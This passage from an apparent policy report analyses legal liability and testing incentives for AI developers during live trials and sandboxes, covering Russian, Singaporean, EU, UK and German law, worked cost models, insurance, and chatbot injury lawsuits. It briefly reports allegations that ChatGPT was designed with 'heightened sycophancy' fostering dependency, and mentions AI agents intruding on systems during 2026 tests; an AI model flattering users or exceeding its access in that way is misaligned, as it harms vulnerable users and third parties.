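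In Russia, the customer has a stronger claim under the contract than under the general law on harm. The Civil Code makes a business liable for performing a contract badly unless force majeure prevented it from doing better, so the firm cannot escape liability by showing that it took care. The customer still has to prove that the advice fell short of what the contract required. The compulsory insurance might not cover the loss, because it applies to harm to life, health and property, and an insurer could argue that a loss on a bad investment is none of these. If the insurer was right and the firm was insolvent, the customer would have to wait with the firm's other creditors.

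In Singapore, the customer can sue for breach of contract or negligence. The Financial Advisers Act also allows claims over recommendations made without a reasonable basis, if the Act applies to the firm and the regulator has not relaxed that rule for the test. If the firm belongs to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, the customer can have the dispute decided there without a lawsuit. But Singapore has no scheme like the UK's that compensates customers for bad advice when a firm collapses.

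### Does consent reduce the claim?

Consent to take part in a test does not usually remove the right to compensation. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the provider remains liable even to people who gave informed consent. In *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act*, Buocz and Pfotenhauer (2023) examined how the draft Act would apply to an AI system that detects skin cancer. They criticised the draft sandbox rules for not requiring informed consent and recommended borrowing from clinical investigations of medical devices. They were concerned with whether people would know what they were joining, not with whether they could claim compensation afterwards.

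Consent has a more direct effect in Spain's financial sandbox. Before the test, each participant must sign a plainly written document that explains the risks and the guarantee, using a template the supervisor has approved. If the firm had clearly warned that the adviser might recommend unsuitable funds, the customer could not claim for an undisclosed risk but could still allege carelessness or a technical failure. The customer can leave the test at any time without compensating the firm.

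In the UK and Singapore, voluntarily accepting a risk can be a complete defence to negligence. Courts apply it narrowly, because a person can know that something is dangerous without agreeing to bear the loss from someone else's carelessness. Both countries also stop companies from using the defence against passengers where motor insurance is compulsory, in Singapore's case under section 5 of the *Motor Vehicles (Third-Party Risks and Compensation) Act 1960* (Singapore Statutes Online).

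German law bars a business that charges passengers from excluding its strict liability for their injuries, but this ban does not cover free transport. A company offering free trial rides might therefore be able to exclude strict liability, though its standard terms could not exclude liability for injuries caused by carelessness.

Russia's Civil Code lets a court refuse compensation if the victim requested or consented to the harm and the defendant's conduct did not offend society's moral principles. A customer who agrees to try an AI adviser has not consented to losing money, so they should still be able to claim.

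None of these rules lets a participant's consent bind a passer-by. Singapore's transport minister can require a company to publish the area, dates and participants of a vehicle trial in advance, but a person who walks through the area has not agreed to give up a claim. A resident who signed up to ride the shuttle and was hit while crossing the street has not agreed to this either, because the agreement applied to the ride.

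### Can the victim sue the regulator?

The customer will rarely succeed against a financial regulator. Spain's sandbox law exempts the authorities from liability for damage during a test, although Spanish public bodies can ordinarily owe compensation for harm caused by public services even if nobody was careless. The law also bars the protocol from requiring the state to reimburse the firm's losses.

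In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects the FCA from claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has similar protection for acts done in good faith. In Russia, the state is liable for unlawful acts by its bodies and officials, so a victim suing the state would need to show that a regulator broke the law when it approved or supervised the test.

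Under German law, the state can be liable if an official breaches a duty owed to the victim. But if the official was merely careless, the state pays only when the victim cannot get compensation elsewhere. The motor insurer's payment would therefore normally rule out a claim against the authority that approved the shuttle trial.

English courts rarely hold a public body liable for failing to protect someone from a danger it did not create. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police officers placed a warning sign on an icy road and took it away when they left. A driver died in a collision there soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police owed him no duty of care, because they had not made the road more dangerous than they found it.

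The passer-by could answer that an approval does create a danger if the shuttle could not have run without it. *Perrett v Collins* (1998) offers some support, because the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. The argument would be strongest against a body that had examined the shuttle itself. But the UK does not require a permit for an ordinary vehicle trial, so there may be no such body.

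Singapore's Land Transport Authority assesses vehicles before trials, which makes a claim against it easier to frame. The passer-by would still have to satisfy the *Spandeck* test and show that the assessment was careless. A court might also worry that liability would make the authority too cautious about approving trials.

Tran's argument that the state should share the cost is stronger where a sandbox's design was flawed, for instance because the authority admitted firms too easily or supervised them too little. But the existing rules mostly leave the tester as the only party an injured person can realistically sue.

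### Does approval show that the tester took care?

Approval makes no difference to the passer-by's main claim in Germany or Russia, because that claim does not depend on carelessness. It matters more in the UK and Singapore, where how much it helps the tester should depend on what the regulator checked. If independent engineers had tested the shuttle in the situation that later caused the accident and missed the flaw, the company could argue that a careful developer would have missed it too. An EU authority's approval is no evidence that the tester took care if the authority gave it simply by not replying.

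*Budden v BP Oil* (1980) is a useful English precedent for testers. The Court of Appeal struck out negligence claims brought on behalf of children exposed to lead from petrol, because the oil companies had kept within the government's limits. However, those limits were a national standard that ministers had laid before Parliament, whereas approval of a single trial is usually a narrower decision that relies heavily on information from the company.

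Sandbox participation is also weak evidence in the EU. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that completing a sandbox does not create a presumption that the system complies with the Act. She worries that this will make sandboxes less attractive to companies.

Singapore's Road Traffic Act expressly preserves the liability of a driver or owner whose vehicle causes a public or private nuisance, even if the vehicle was on an approved trial. The provision does not mention negligence, but a court would probably be just as reluctant to treat approval of the trial as a defence to a negligence claim.

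Approval can also count against the tester. If the Land Transport Authority had approved the shuttle only for dry weather and the company ran it in a storm, the passer-by could use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

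## How does liability change what developers test before release?

A developer that will have to pay for the harm a flaw causes has a reason to look for the flaw before an accident happens. However, some liability rules make it cheaper not to look, and others encourage developers to test on public streets when a laboratory would be better.

### When not testing is cheaper

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause €50 million of harm after release. A €1 million test would find the flaw, and the developer could then repair it for €5 million. Without the test, the expected harm is €5 million (10% of €50 million). With the test, the expected cost is €1.5 million (€1 million for the test plus 10% of the €5 million repair). Society is therefore better off if the developer tests.

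Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so its costs match society's. The test replaces a 10% chance of paying €50 million with a 10% chance of paying €5 million. This saves an expected €4.5 million, far more than the €1 million the test costs.

When the developer is liable only for flaws it knew about, skipping the test costs it nothing, because it knows of no flaws. If it tests, it can expect to spend €1.5 million. This rule rewards developers for not testing, though it may seem fair because it targets companies that release systems they know to be dangerous. A court can remove this incentive by holding the developer liable for flaws a careful company would have found. Skipping the test would then again have an expected cost of €5 million, which is more than the cost of testing.

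Even strict liability fails to make a developer test its system if the developer cannot pay for the harm. A start-up with only €8 million to lose has an expected loss of €0.8 million if it releases the system untested, which is less than the cost of testing.

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €5 million | €1.5 million | Test |
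| Liability only for known flaws | Nothing | €1.5 million | Don't test |
| Liability for flaws the developer should have found | €5 million | €1.5 million | Test |
| Strict liability, but only €8 million to lose | €0.8 million | €1.5 million | Don't test |

In general, a strictly liable developer gains from testing if *q* × (*L* − *r*) is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance of a flaw, *L* is what the developer would have to pay for the harm, *r* is the cost of repair and *c* is the cost of the test. With the numbers above, the developer gains from testing only if it would have to pay more than €15 million for the harm. A rich company that expects its victims to recover less than €15 million therefore has as little reason to test as a company that has less than €15 million.

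Most laws that apply to live tests impose strict liability or base liability on what the company should have known. California's hacking law is closer to the rule on known flaws, because it covers only knowing access. If OpenAI can defeat the claim over Hugging Face by showing that nobody at the company knew what its agents were doing, developers that monitor their tests closely will run a greater legal risk than those that don't. The doctrine of willful blindness limits this problem, but it applies only to companies that already suspected something.

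The economist Steven Shavell studied the general problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), he showed that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about a risk as is worthwhile for society, and then to take the right amount of care. Under fault liability, the result depends on how courts define carelessness, especially on whether they consider a company's decision not to investigate.

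Strict liability gives companies a reason to test only until further testing would cost more than the expected harm it prevents. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. Spending 3 on precautions cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%, which reduces the expected loss by 5. Spending another 3 cuts the chance only to 8%, which reduces the expected loss by 2. A strictly liable company would spend the first 3 but not the second, and would pay for the accidents that still happened.

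### When the test itself can hurt people

The example so far assumes that the test is harmless and finds every flaw. Suppose instead that the developer can choose between two tests, each costing €1 million. A laboratory test hurts nobody but finds the flaw only 60% of the time. A live test always finds it but puts outsiders at risk.

After a laboratory test, the developer still has a 4% chance of releasing a flawed system, which leaves €2 million of expected harm. The test and expected repairs bring the total to €3.3 million. The live test and expected repairs cost €1.5 million, plus the expected harm to outsiders. The table shows what the developer itself would expect to pay.

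| Rule | No test | Laboratory test | Live test | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability throughout; live test expected to do €1 million of harm | €5 million | €3.3 million | €2.5 million | Live test |
| Strict liability throughout; live test expected to do €3 million of harm | €5 million | €3.3 million | €4.5 million | Laboratory test |
| Strict liability only after release; live test expected to do €3 million of harm | €5 million | €3.3 million | €1.5 million | Live test |
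| Fault liability throughout; courts accept either test as enough care | €5 million | €1.3 million | €1.5 million | Laboratory test |

Under strict liability throughout, the developer chooses the live test if it expects that test to do less than €1.8 million of harm to outsiders, and the laboratory test otherwise. It could also run the laboratory test first, and the live test only if the laboratory test finds nothing. If the flaw is what makes the live test dangerous, this sequence is the cheapest plan when the live test's expected harm is between about €1.6 million and €2.1 million. The range is probably wider in practice, because laboratory tests often cost much less than live ones. This helps to explain why the usual advice is to start with simulation and finish on public roads.

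If the developer is strictly liable only for harm that occurs after release, it has too much reason to test in public. It would choose a live test expected to do €3 million of harm, because outsiders would bear that cost, even though the live test would cost society €4.5 million in total, compared with €3.3 million for the laboratory test.

The UK could come close to this position when its new approval system starts in 2027. Insurers will have to pay for accidents caused by approved vehicles even if no one proves fault, but this rule won't cover ordinary trials. If insurers pass their costs on through premiums, companies will have a financial reason to find flaws during trials, when accidents cost them less. The arrangement might still benefit society, because safety operators prevent many accidents, but people injured in careful trials would bear part of the expense.

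Fault liability throughout can have the opposite effect. If courts accept a laboratory test as enough care, the developer pays nothing for the flaws the test misses, so it has no reason to run a live test, even one that would do only €1 million of harm and save society money overall. It may also spend too much on the laboratory test. In this example, it would pay up to €4.7 million for a test worth €2.7 million to society, because passing the test removes its liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a related result by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, that companies can have too much reason to gather information because they escape liability by meeting the standard of care.

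A developer runs neither test if it expects to pay little for harm after release. A company with few assets is likely to expect this, as is a developer of software such as a credit model, because the people it harms lose only money and often cannot recover it.

The intrusions of 2026 showed that laboratory tests can also cause harm. A developer that was strictly liable for such intrusions would compare the cost of better isolation with the expected damage. But courts in California and England rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss, so liability currently gives developers there little reason to spend more on isolation.

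Strict liability could also discourage some live tests that benefit other companies. If a live test exposed a weakness shared by several developers' systems, all of them could fix it, but the company that ran the test would pay for any accident. Governments can address this by subsidising the test or paying for its results. If the law instead stopped injured passers-by from claiming compensation, they would in effect subsidise the test by bearing their own losses.

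### What a court cannot see

Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that courts need more information under fault liability than under strict liability, because they must decide how much care was reasonable and how much the company took. Under fault liability, a company gains little in court from a precaution that leaves no evidence. A strictly liable company still has a reason to take that precaution, because fewer accidents mean lower payments.

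The same applies to the amount of testing. Suppose each extra day of a delivery van's trial costs €2,000 in precautions, causes €1,000 of expected harm and yields data worth €2,500 to the company. Society loses €500 a day. Under fault liability, a careful company pays only for the precautions and gains €500 a day, so it continues. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the harm, so it stops the trial.

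In Shavell's model, a careful company under fault liability keeps expanding its activity until the benefit of one more unit falls to the cost of taking care. Under strict liability, it stops when the benefit falls to the full cost to society, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm (the probability of an accident times the harm it would cause). The difference is largest for activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, as early live tests often are.

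Courts could in theory ask whether a company needed to drive so many test miles, but they rarely do, partly because they would have to estimate the value of the data.

Fault liability can work better when the victim has more control over the risk. Shavell illustrates this with a commercial freezer and a microwave oven that might leak radiation. Fault liability suits the freezer because the business that buys it understands the risk of a breakdown and decides how well to maintain it and how much food to store in it. Strict liability suits the microwave because users know little about the danger and can do little to reduce it, and a court would struggle to judge the design. A company that tries out a supplier's beta software on its own accounts is more like the freezer's owner, while a cyclist near a test vehicle is more like the microwave user.

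### Test records as evidence

A developer may also avoid a test because records of it could be used against the developer in court. Shavell warns that fault liability can discourage safety research in this way. A court has to decide whether a company should have pursued a line of research, often years later and with little information about what it could have achieved. The court may not discover that the opportunity existed if the company never starts, but a preliminary study could provide evidence against the company.

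Because of liability, a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody write a proposal to test for a risk. Suppose an engineer proposes an experiment to find out whether a chatbot encourages delusions in vulnerable users. If managers reject the idea, the proposal shows that the company had thought of the risk and knew how to check for it. If they approve it and the results are bad, the company has to fix the chatbot or knowingly release a dangerous product, which in some US states can also lead to punitive damages.

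The strength of this incentive depends on how likely a victim is to prove that the developer should have run the test. In the original example, with a test that finds every flaw, the developer would skip the test if it thought this chance was below 30%, because its expected liability would then be less than the €1.5 million cost of testing and repair.

Shavell points out that uncertainty about what a court will consider adequate can also lead a company to do more research than is worthwhile, much as doctors order unnecessary scans to protect themselves against lawsuits.

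Good test records protect a company that tested properly, and a missing test can count against it. Records matter less under strict liability, because the company pays whether or not it knew of the flaw. They still matter to the development-risk defence in EU product liability law, but a company cannot strengthen that defence by failing to look for flaws.

Governments can also require companies to run tests and keep records. Singapore's data recorders and the EU's compulsory test plans make it harder for companies to avoid creating evidence. But regulators have to know which tests to require. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Manufacturers must expose mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes but do not have to test whether the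 smoke is toxic. Regulators know much less about how AI agents can fail than about how brakes can fail.

A further option is to keep some evidence out of court. Under US federal rules, a victim cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective. This lets a company fix a flaw without appearing to admit fault. But courts usually do not extend the protection to the company's investigation of the accident, and extending it could deprive victims of their best evidence. Some proposals would go further and give a safe harbour to developers that test to a set standard.

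### Duties to disclose the results

A duty to publish test results can also reduce testing, because a company that tests can no longer hide bad results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is, while customers know only the average risk. A company with a safe product therefore gains by publishing its results. If disclosure is voluntary, a company with bad results stays silent. Customers become suspicious of silent companies but cannot tell whether a company is hiding bad results or never ran the test.

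If disclosure is compulsory, a company that gets bad results must publish them and loses sales. Companies therefore have less reason to test, and fewer do. Customers then see every result, but from fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell show that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty to disclose discourages and how useful it is to see the results that companies would otherwise hide.

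Fault liability does not change this, because in the model companies take enough care to avoid liability and customers bear the remaining losses. Under strict liability the two policies have the same effect, because customers know companies will compensate them for any harm. Test results therefore no longer influence what customers buy, and companies gain nothing by hiding them.

The model covers harm to buyers. Passers-by buy nothing, so publishing a bad result would not affect sales to them, but it could lead a regulator to suspend the company's permit. That would give the company a similar reason not to look for problems. The EU's duty to report serious incidents during real-world tests could discourage such tests, because a developer can avoid the duty by staying in the laboratory. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better policy if governments could perfectly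 control how much companies test. For live tests, this is an argument for requiring developers to run certain tests and report the results.

### What insurance changes

Insurance can restore the incentive to test if the insurer checks what testing the developer has done. Suppose the law required the start-up with €8 million to insure against the full €50 million of harm. A fair premium would be €5 million for an untested system and almost nothing for one that had passed the test, so the start-up would save money by testing. If the insurer charged everyone the same premium, the start-up would have no financial reason to test.

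Bajtelsmit and Thistle model a company that does not know whether its activity is safe or dangerous but can find out for free. Finding out helps it choose the right precautions, but the news may be bad, whereas an insured company that stays ignorant pays a predictable premium based on the average danger. They show that a cautious company may therefore prefer not to know, under both strict and fault liability.

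This matters most when repairs are expensive. Suppose the test in the original example were free, but the repair cost €45 million. Testing would leave the company with either no cost or a €45 million bill. The expected cost would be €4.5 million, less than a €5 million premium, but a cautious company might still prefer the premium. If the repair cost only €5 million, very few companies would choose the premium. For AI systems, the repair cost depends on the flaw. Blocking a dangerous command may be cheap, while retraining a large model is expensive.

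Insurers often raise premiums for customers with a poor record, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that this preserves some of the incentive to take care. This works less well for live tests, because a company running its first trial has no record and may close before its policy comes up for renewal. Insurers would have to inspect the company's test plans instead, which requires expertise they may not yet have.

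### Does continued liability keep developers out of sandboxes?

The EU AI Act leaves companies liable for harm to third parties during a sandbox test, and Ahern argues that this may deter some from joining a sandbox. She would have liked more protection for participants and suggests compulsory insurance that would compensate third parties.

Ahern also expects that some well-resourced developers will prefer unsupervised real-world tests because they do not want regulators to see their systems' weaknesses. Liability alone would not explain that choice, because a company testing outside a sandbox is just as liable for harm and loses the sandbox's protection from fines. Exempting these developers from liability to victims would therefore probably not persuade them to test in a sandbox.

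Other writers see sandboxes as a complement to strict liability. Jon Truby and colleagues argued for combining the two in 2022, when the EU was considering strict liability for high-risk AI. A company that must pay for every accident has good reason to want expert help preventing them. If a regulator's advice raised the laboratory test's chance of finding the flaw from 60% to 90%, a strictly liable developer would save an expected €1.35 million, while one liable only for known flaws would save nothing.

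Critics of sandboxes worry more about careless testing. Tran argues that letters promising no enforcement give companies less reason to follow safety standards. Fines can deter dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, whereas people can claim compensation only after an injury.

The effect of relief from fines depends on how much compensation victims can recover. Suppose a precaution costs €300,000 and would prevent €500,000 of expected harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm would take the precaution even without the threat of a fine. If victims could recover only half of their losses, the precaution would save the company €250,000 in compensation, so the company would skip it. An expected fine of more than €50,000 would change that decision. Relief from fines is therefore most dangerous in tests where compensation is unreliable, such as trials of software that causes financial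 loss.

The EU has partly answered Tran's concern by giving companies relief from fines only if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance. This works only if the plan covers the precautions that matter and the authority notices when a company does not take them.

Tran also fears that governments will compete for developers by offering looser sandboxes. Companies lobby constantly for looser rules, while few organised groups campaign for stronger consumer protection except after a crisis. This is a good reason not to let sandbox authorities negotiate compensation, since the people who may be injured are not there to object.

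The best evidence on participation comes from the UK. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2024) studied firms that entered the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox at different times. They found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising capital by 50%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The authority does not release participants from liability to consumers, so firms evidently thought it worthwhile to join without that protection.

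The study does not show whether liability deterred other firms from applying. It measured funding, survival and patents rather than harm to customers, so it is not evidence that participants tested carefully. Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. Financial firms may also care less about injury claims than delivery robot developers do.

### Innovation after liability increased

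The evidence on whether product liability discourages innovation in the United States is mixed, though many policymakers believe it does, according to Galasso and Luo (2024). In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average liability cost in their sample, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

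This pattern fits the theory that moderate liability gives a company reason to spend money on making its product safer, while very high liability may lead it to abandon the product. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense because courts had become more willing to find a product's design defective.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden increase in liability risk for companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. After the manufacturer of a jaw implant went bankrupt around 1990, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of the material. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that innovation in implants fell sharply relative to other medical technologies, but they found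 no significant effect on the suppliers' patents for plastics. Congress limited the suppliers' liability in 1998.

The developers of general-purpose models are in a similar position to DuPont. They supply a component to many small companies that may be unable to pay for an accident, and a victim will look for a defendant with money. A model developer could respond by banning medical or automotive uses in its contracts, which would deny the model to companies that build those products. But DuPont lost little by leaving the implant market because it was tiny for the company, while selling models is the main business of some AI developers. These developers also have more control over how their product behaves than a plastics company has over an implant.

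Lawsuits seem to have a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) uses records of lawsuits against leading medical device companies and data on their new products. Both defendants and their competitors introduced fewer products in categories where lawsuits had occurred. The paper found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

It is hard to tell from counts of products and patents whether the companies were testing more. A company that launches fewer devices but files as many patents as before may be spending longer on safety tests, or it may have shelved useful products. Fewer launches could be good for patients if the unreleased devices were dangerous.

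The medical findings should apply only loosely to AI. Device manufacturers usually need a regulator's permission to sell a risky product, so they cannot skip the tests, but many AI developers can. A rule that makes it profitable not to know about a product's risks could therefore do more damage in the AI industry. Courts also readily compensate patients for physical injury from a failed implant, while someone who loses money because of faulty software often has a much weaker claim, so liability is a weaker threat to the software's developer.

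The ease of withdrawing software also makes live tests more attractive relative to laboratory tests, under any liability rule. A company can send a new version to a small share of its users and withdraw it within hours, whereas removing a medical implant may require surgery.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI developers test more or less when their liability changes. Researchers may soon be able to measure this by comparing how developers release software in EU countries that have adopted the new Product Liability Directive with how they release it in countries that are late to adopt it. The comparison would be difficult if developers release the same product across Europe at once.

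### What test programmes did after accidents

Companies have changed their testing sharply after serious accidents, although liability was only one possible reason. After the 2018 death in Tempe, Uber stopped its automated vehicle tests in every city. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there, and Uber closed its Arizona programme in May. It resumed public-road tests in Pittsburgh that December with two employees in each vehicle, at low speeds and only in daylight. Two years later it agreed to sell its automated vehicle business to Aurora, another developer.

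Uber had settled the family's claim early, so it cannot explain all the changes that followed. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia also paused their tests on public roads, even though neither was liable for the accident. They may have wanted to check their own systems for similar flaws or to avoid bad publicity.

Cruise stopped all its driverless operations in October 2023 after California suspended its permits. It returned to the roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The reported settlement with the injured woman was about a thousandth of that amount. Losing the permits stopped the service immediately, which a settlement of that size could not have done.

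Regulators can also act when there is nobody to compensate, as Singapore's transport authority did after Grab's near miss. The risk of losing permission to test probably gives a well-funded vehicle developer more reason to be careful than the cost of a single injury claim. A company that doesn't need a permit to test its software does not face that risk.

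## Can liability reach harm that is spread thin or appears late?

Liability can reach a serious injury from a general-purpose model if the victim can document what happened. It mostly misses losses of a few euros each and injuries that show up only in statistics. Because these models can do many tasks and run inside many products, a single test may involve a million people. Such a test can cause diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people that each loses little or cannot show that the system caused their loss. It can also cause delayed harm, which appears only after the test ends.

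### Which harms count

A claimant must first have suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates. The European Union's Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a trial user who developed clinical depression because of a chatbot could claim, while one who only became lonelier probably could not. Negligence law in England and Singapore similarly requires a recognised psychiatric illness. Russia's Civil Code is broader on paper, because it lets courts compensate mental suffering without a diagnosis if someone has violated a person's non-material rights, such as health or privacy.

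The Directive excludes purely financial loss, so someone who overpaid tax on a chatbot's advice would have to claim under contract law, consumer law or negligence.

Damage to public debate is even harder to address through liability. If a trial version of a chatbot gives a million voters slightly slanted answers about an election, the country may be worse off, but no voter has lost anything a court could compensate. A person defamed by a chatbot can sue, but only over their own reputation, and even that claim is hard to win. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT.

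Governments can sometimes sue where individuals cannot. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. The harms they allege include poor tax advice and weaker critical thinking, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November also rely on danger to the public. They ask only for a court order, so nobody would be compensated if they won (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

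### The chatbot injury suits

Of these harms, psychological injury has led to the most advanced court claims. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 the judge let her product liability claims go ahead, treating the app's design as a product even if the ideas in its conversations were not. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The settlement also covered the company's founders and Google, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

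The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT. In February, a judge ordered that 12 California lawsuits be coordinated (Superior Court of California (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). The plaintiffs who requested coordination allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, through features such as a memory for intimate details and "heightened sycophancy". In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect at least 50 cases, and the litigation could last for years (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December there were 33 coordinated cases (Focal News (2026), in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

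A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If so, strict product liability would not apply, and the families would have to prove carelessness. OpenAI has made the same argument in Florida, where it faces three suits over a mass shooting at a university (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The new EU Directive settles the question for European claimants by counting software as a product.

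These lawsuits concern products already on general release, but a trial user would face the same arguments. Sycophancy is also the fault that OpenAI's A/B test of its GPT-4o update missed in 2025.

### Finding the right defendant

Suppose a start-up builds a counselling app on another company's model, and the app's advice harms someone during a trial. Under the Directive, the victim can sue both companies, because the model is a component of the app. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or from the start-up's instructions.

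A further difficulty arises when the user harms somebody else. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits against OpenAI (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that the company flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities, and that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the attacker. In a separate case over a murder-suicide, a federal judge refused to wait for the California cases to finish. He reasoned that a duty to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and that those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

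Under the Directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. The victim must still prove that the product was defective, which is difficult if the chatbot only repeated facts that anyone could have looked up.

### A one in eleven chance

Suppose a million people test a chatbot for six months. In that time, 1,000 of them would have developed a serious psychological illness without the chatbot, and it causes another 100 cases that nobody can tell apart from the rest.

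The probability of causation is the chance that a given victim would not have been injured without the system. Here it is 100 in 1,100, or about 9%. Courts in England and Singapore require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. German courts generally require more, because the judge must be convinced. All 1,100 claims therefore fail, and the developer pays nothing for the 100 illnesses it caused.

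The result reverses when the system more than doubles the ordinary risk. If the chatbot caused 1,100 extra cases, there would be a 52% probability that it caused the illness of any one of the 2,100 victims. All of them could recover full damages, and the developer would pay for 1,000 illnesses that it did not cause. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court acknowledged that the ordinary test produces both kinds of mistake.

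A victim can overcome the 9% figure with evidence about their own case, which chatbot users often have. In one of the ChatGPT lawsuits, the family of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy relies on conversations in which he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself. Such a transcript can show how the chatbot responded and whether the user's behaviour changed afterwards, but it does not prove causation, because an ill person may raise the subject first. Someone harmed by a slightly biased credit model has no comparable evidence.

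Statistical evidence may be easier to get from an A/B test than after release, because the test has a comparison group. If another million users kept the old version, about 1,000 of them would fall ill, compared with 1,100 in the test group. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, the numbers would be 100 and 110, and chance would produce such a gap about half the time. The company would also have to find out who fell ill, which its usage data may not show.

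### Paying in proportion to the probability

Under proportional liability, a defendant pays each victim the value of the injury multiplied by the probability that it caused the injury. If the harm from each illness is valued at €55,000, each of the 1,100 victims would receive one eleventh of that, or €5,000. The developer would pay €5.5 million in total, which equals the cost of the 100 illnesses it caused.

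| Rule | Each victim receives | Developer pays | Harm the developer caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability must exceed 50% | Nothing | Nothing | €5.5 million |
| Proportional liability | €5,000 | €5.5 million | €5.5 million |
| Full payment for raising the risk | €55,000 | €60.5 million | €5.5 million |

Proportional liability gives the developer the right incentive, but it compensates people badly. The 100 people the chatbot made ill receive a small fraction of their loss, and the other 1,000 receive money for illnesses it did not cause. A €5,000 award might not cover the cost of an expert witness. The calculation is also sensitive to small errors in the statistics. If the ordinary number of cases were 1,050 instead of 1,000, the chatbot would have caused only 50 of the 1,100, and the developer should pay half as much.

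### Why courts made an exception for asbestos

English law already departs from the 50% rule for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by asbestos. Many victims had worked for several careless employers, and doctors could not tell whose asbestos had triggered the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords allowed these victims to claim from any employer that had materially increased their risk.

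Four years later, in *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma almost immediately. Under section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, each responsible employer is liable to the victim for the whole damage and can seek contributions from the others. Employers still pay only in proportion to their share of the risk for asbestos-related lung cancer, which the Act does not cover, as At Work Partnership explains in its account of *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016).

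The mesothelioma rule can help a claimant whose case is statistically weak. In *Sienkiewicz*, the employer had increased Enid Costello's total exposure to asbestos by only 18%. If risk is proportional to exposure, the probability that the employer caused her disease was 18 in 118, or about 15%. The court rejected the employer's argument that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure, and held it liable in full.

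If a court extended the rule to chatbots, all 1,100 victims could argue that the test had increased their risk. If the developer had to compensate them all in full, it would owe €60.5 million for a test that caused €5.5 million of harm, and companies might abandon tests that did more good than harm. Damages in proportion to the developer's share of the risk, as in *Heneghan*, would avoid that problem.

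However, English judges have been reluctant to go further. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords narrowly refused to compensate him for the lost chance, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. The case for an exception is also weaker for psychological illness than for mesothelioma, because psychological illness has many possible causes. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a hospital's mistake was one of several possible causes of a premature baby's blindness, and the Lords would not presume that the mistake had caused the blindness.

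### Dividing liability by market share

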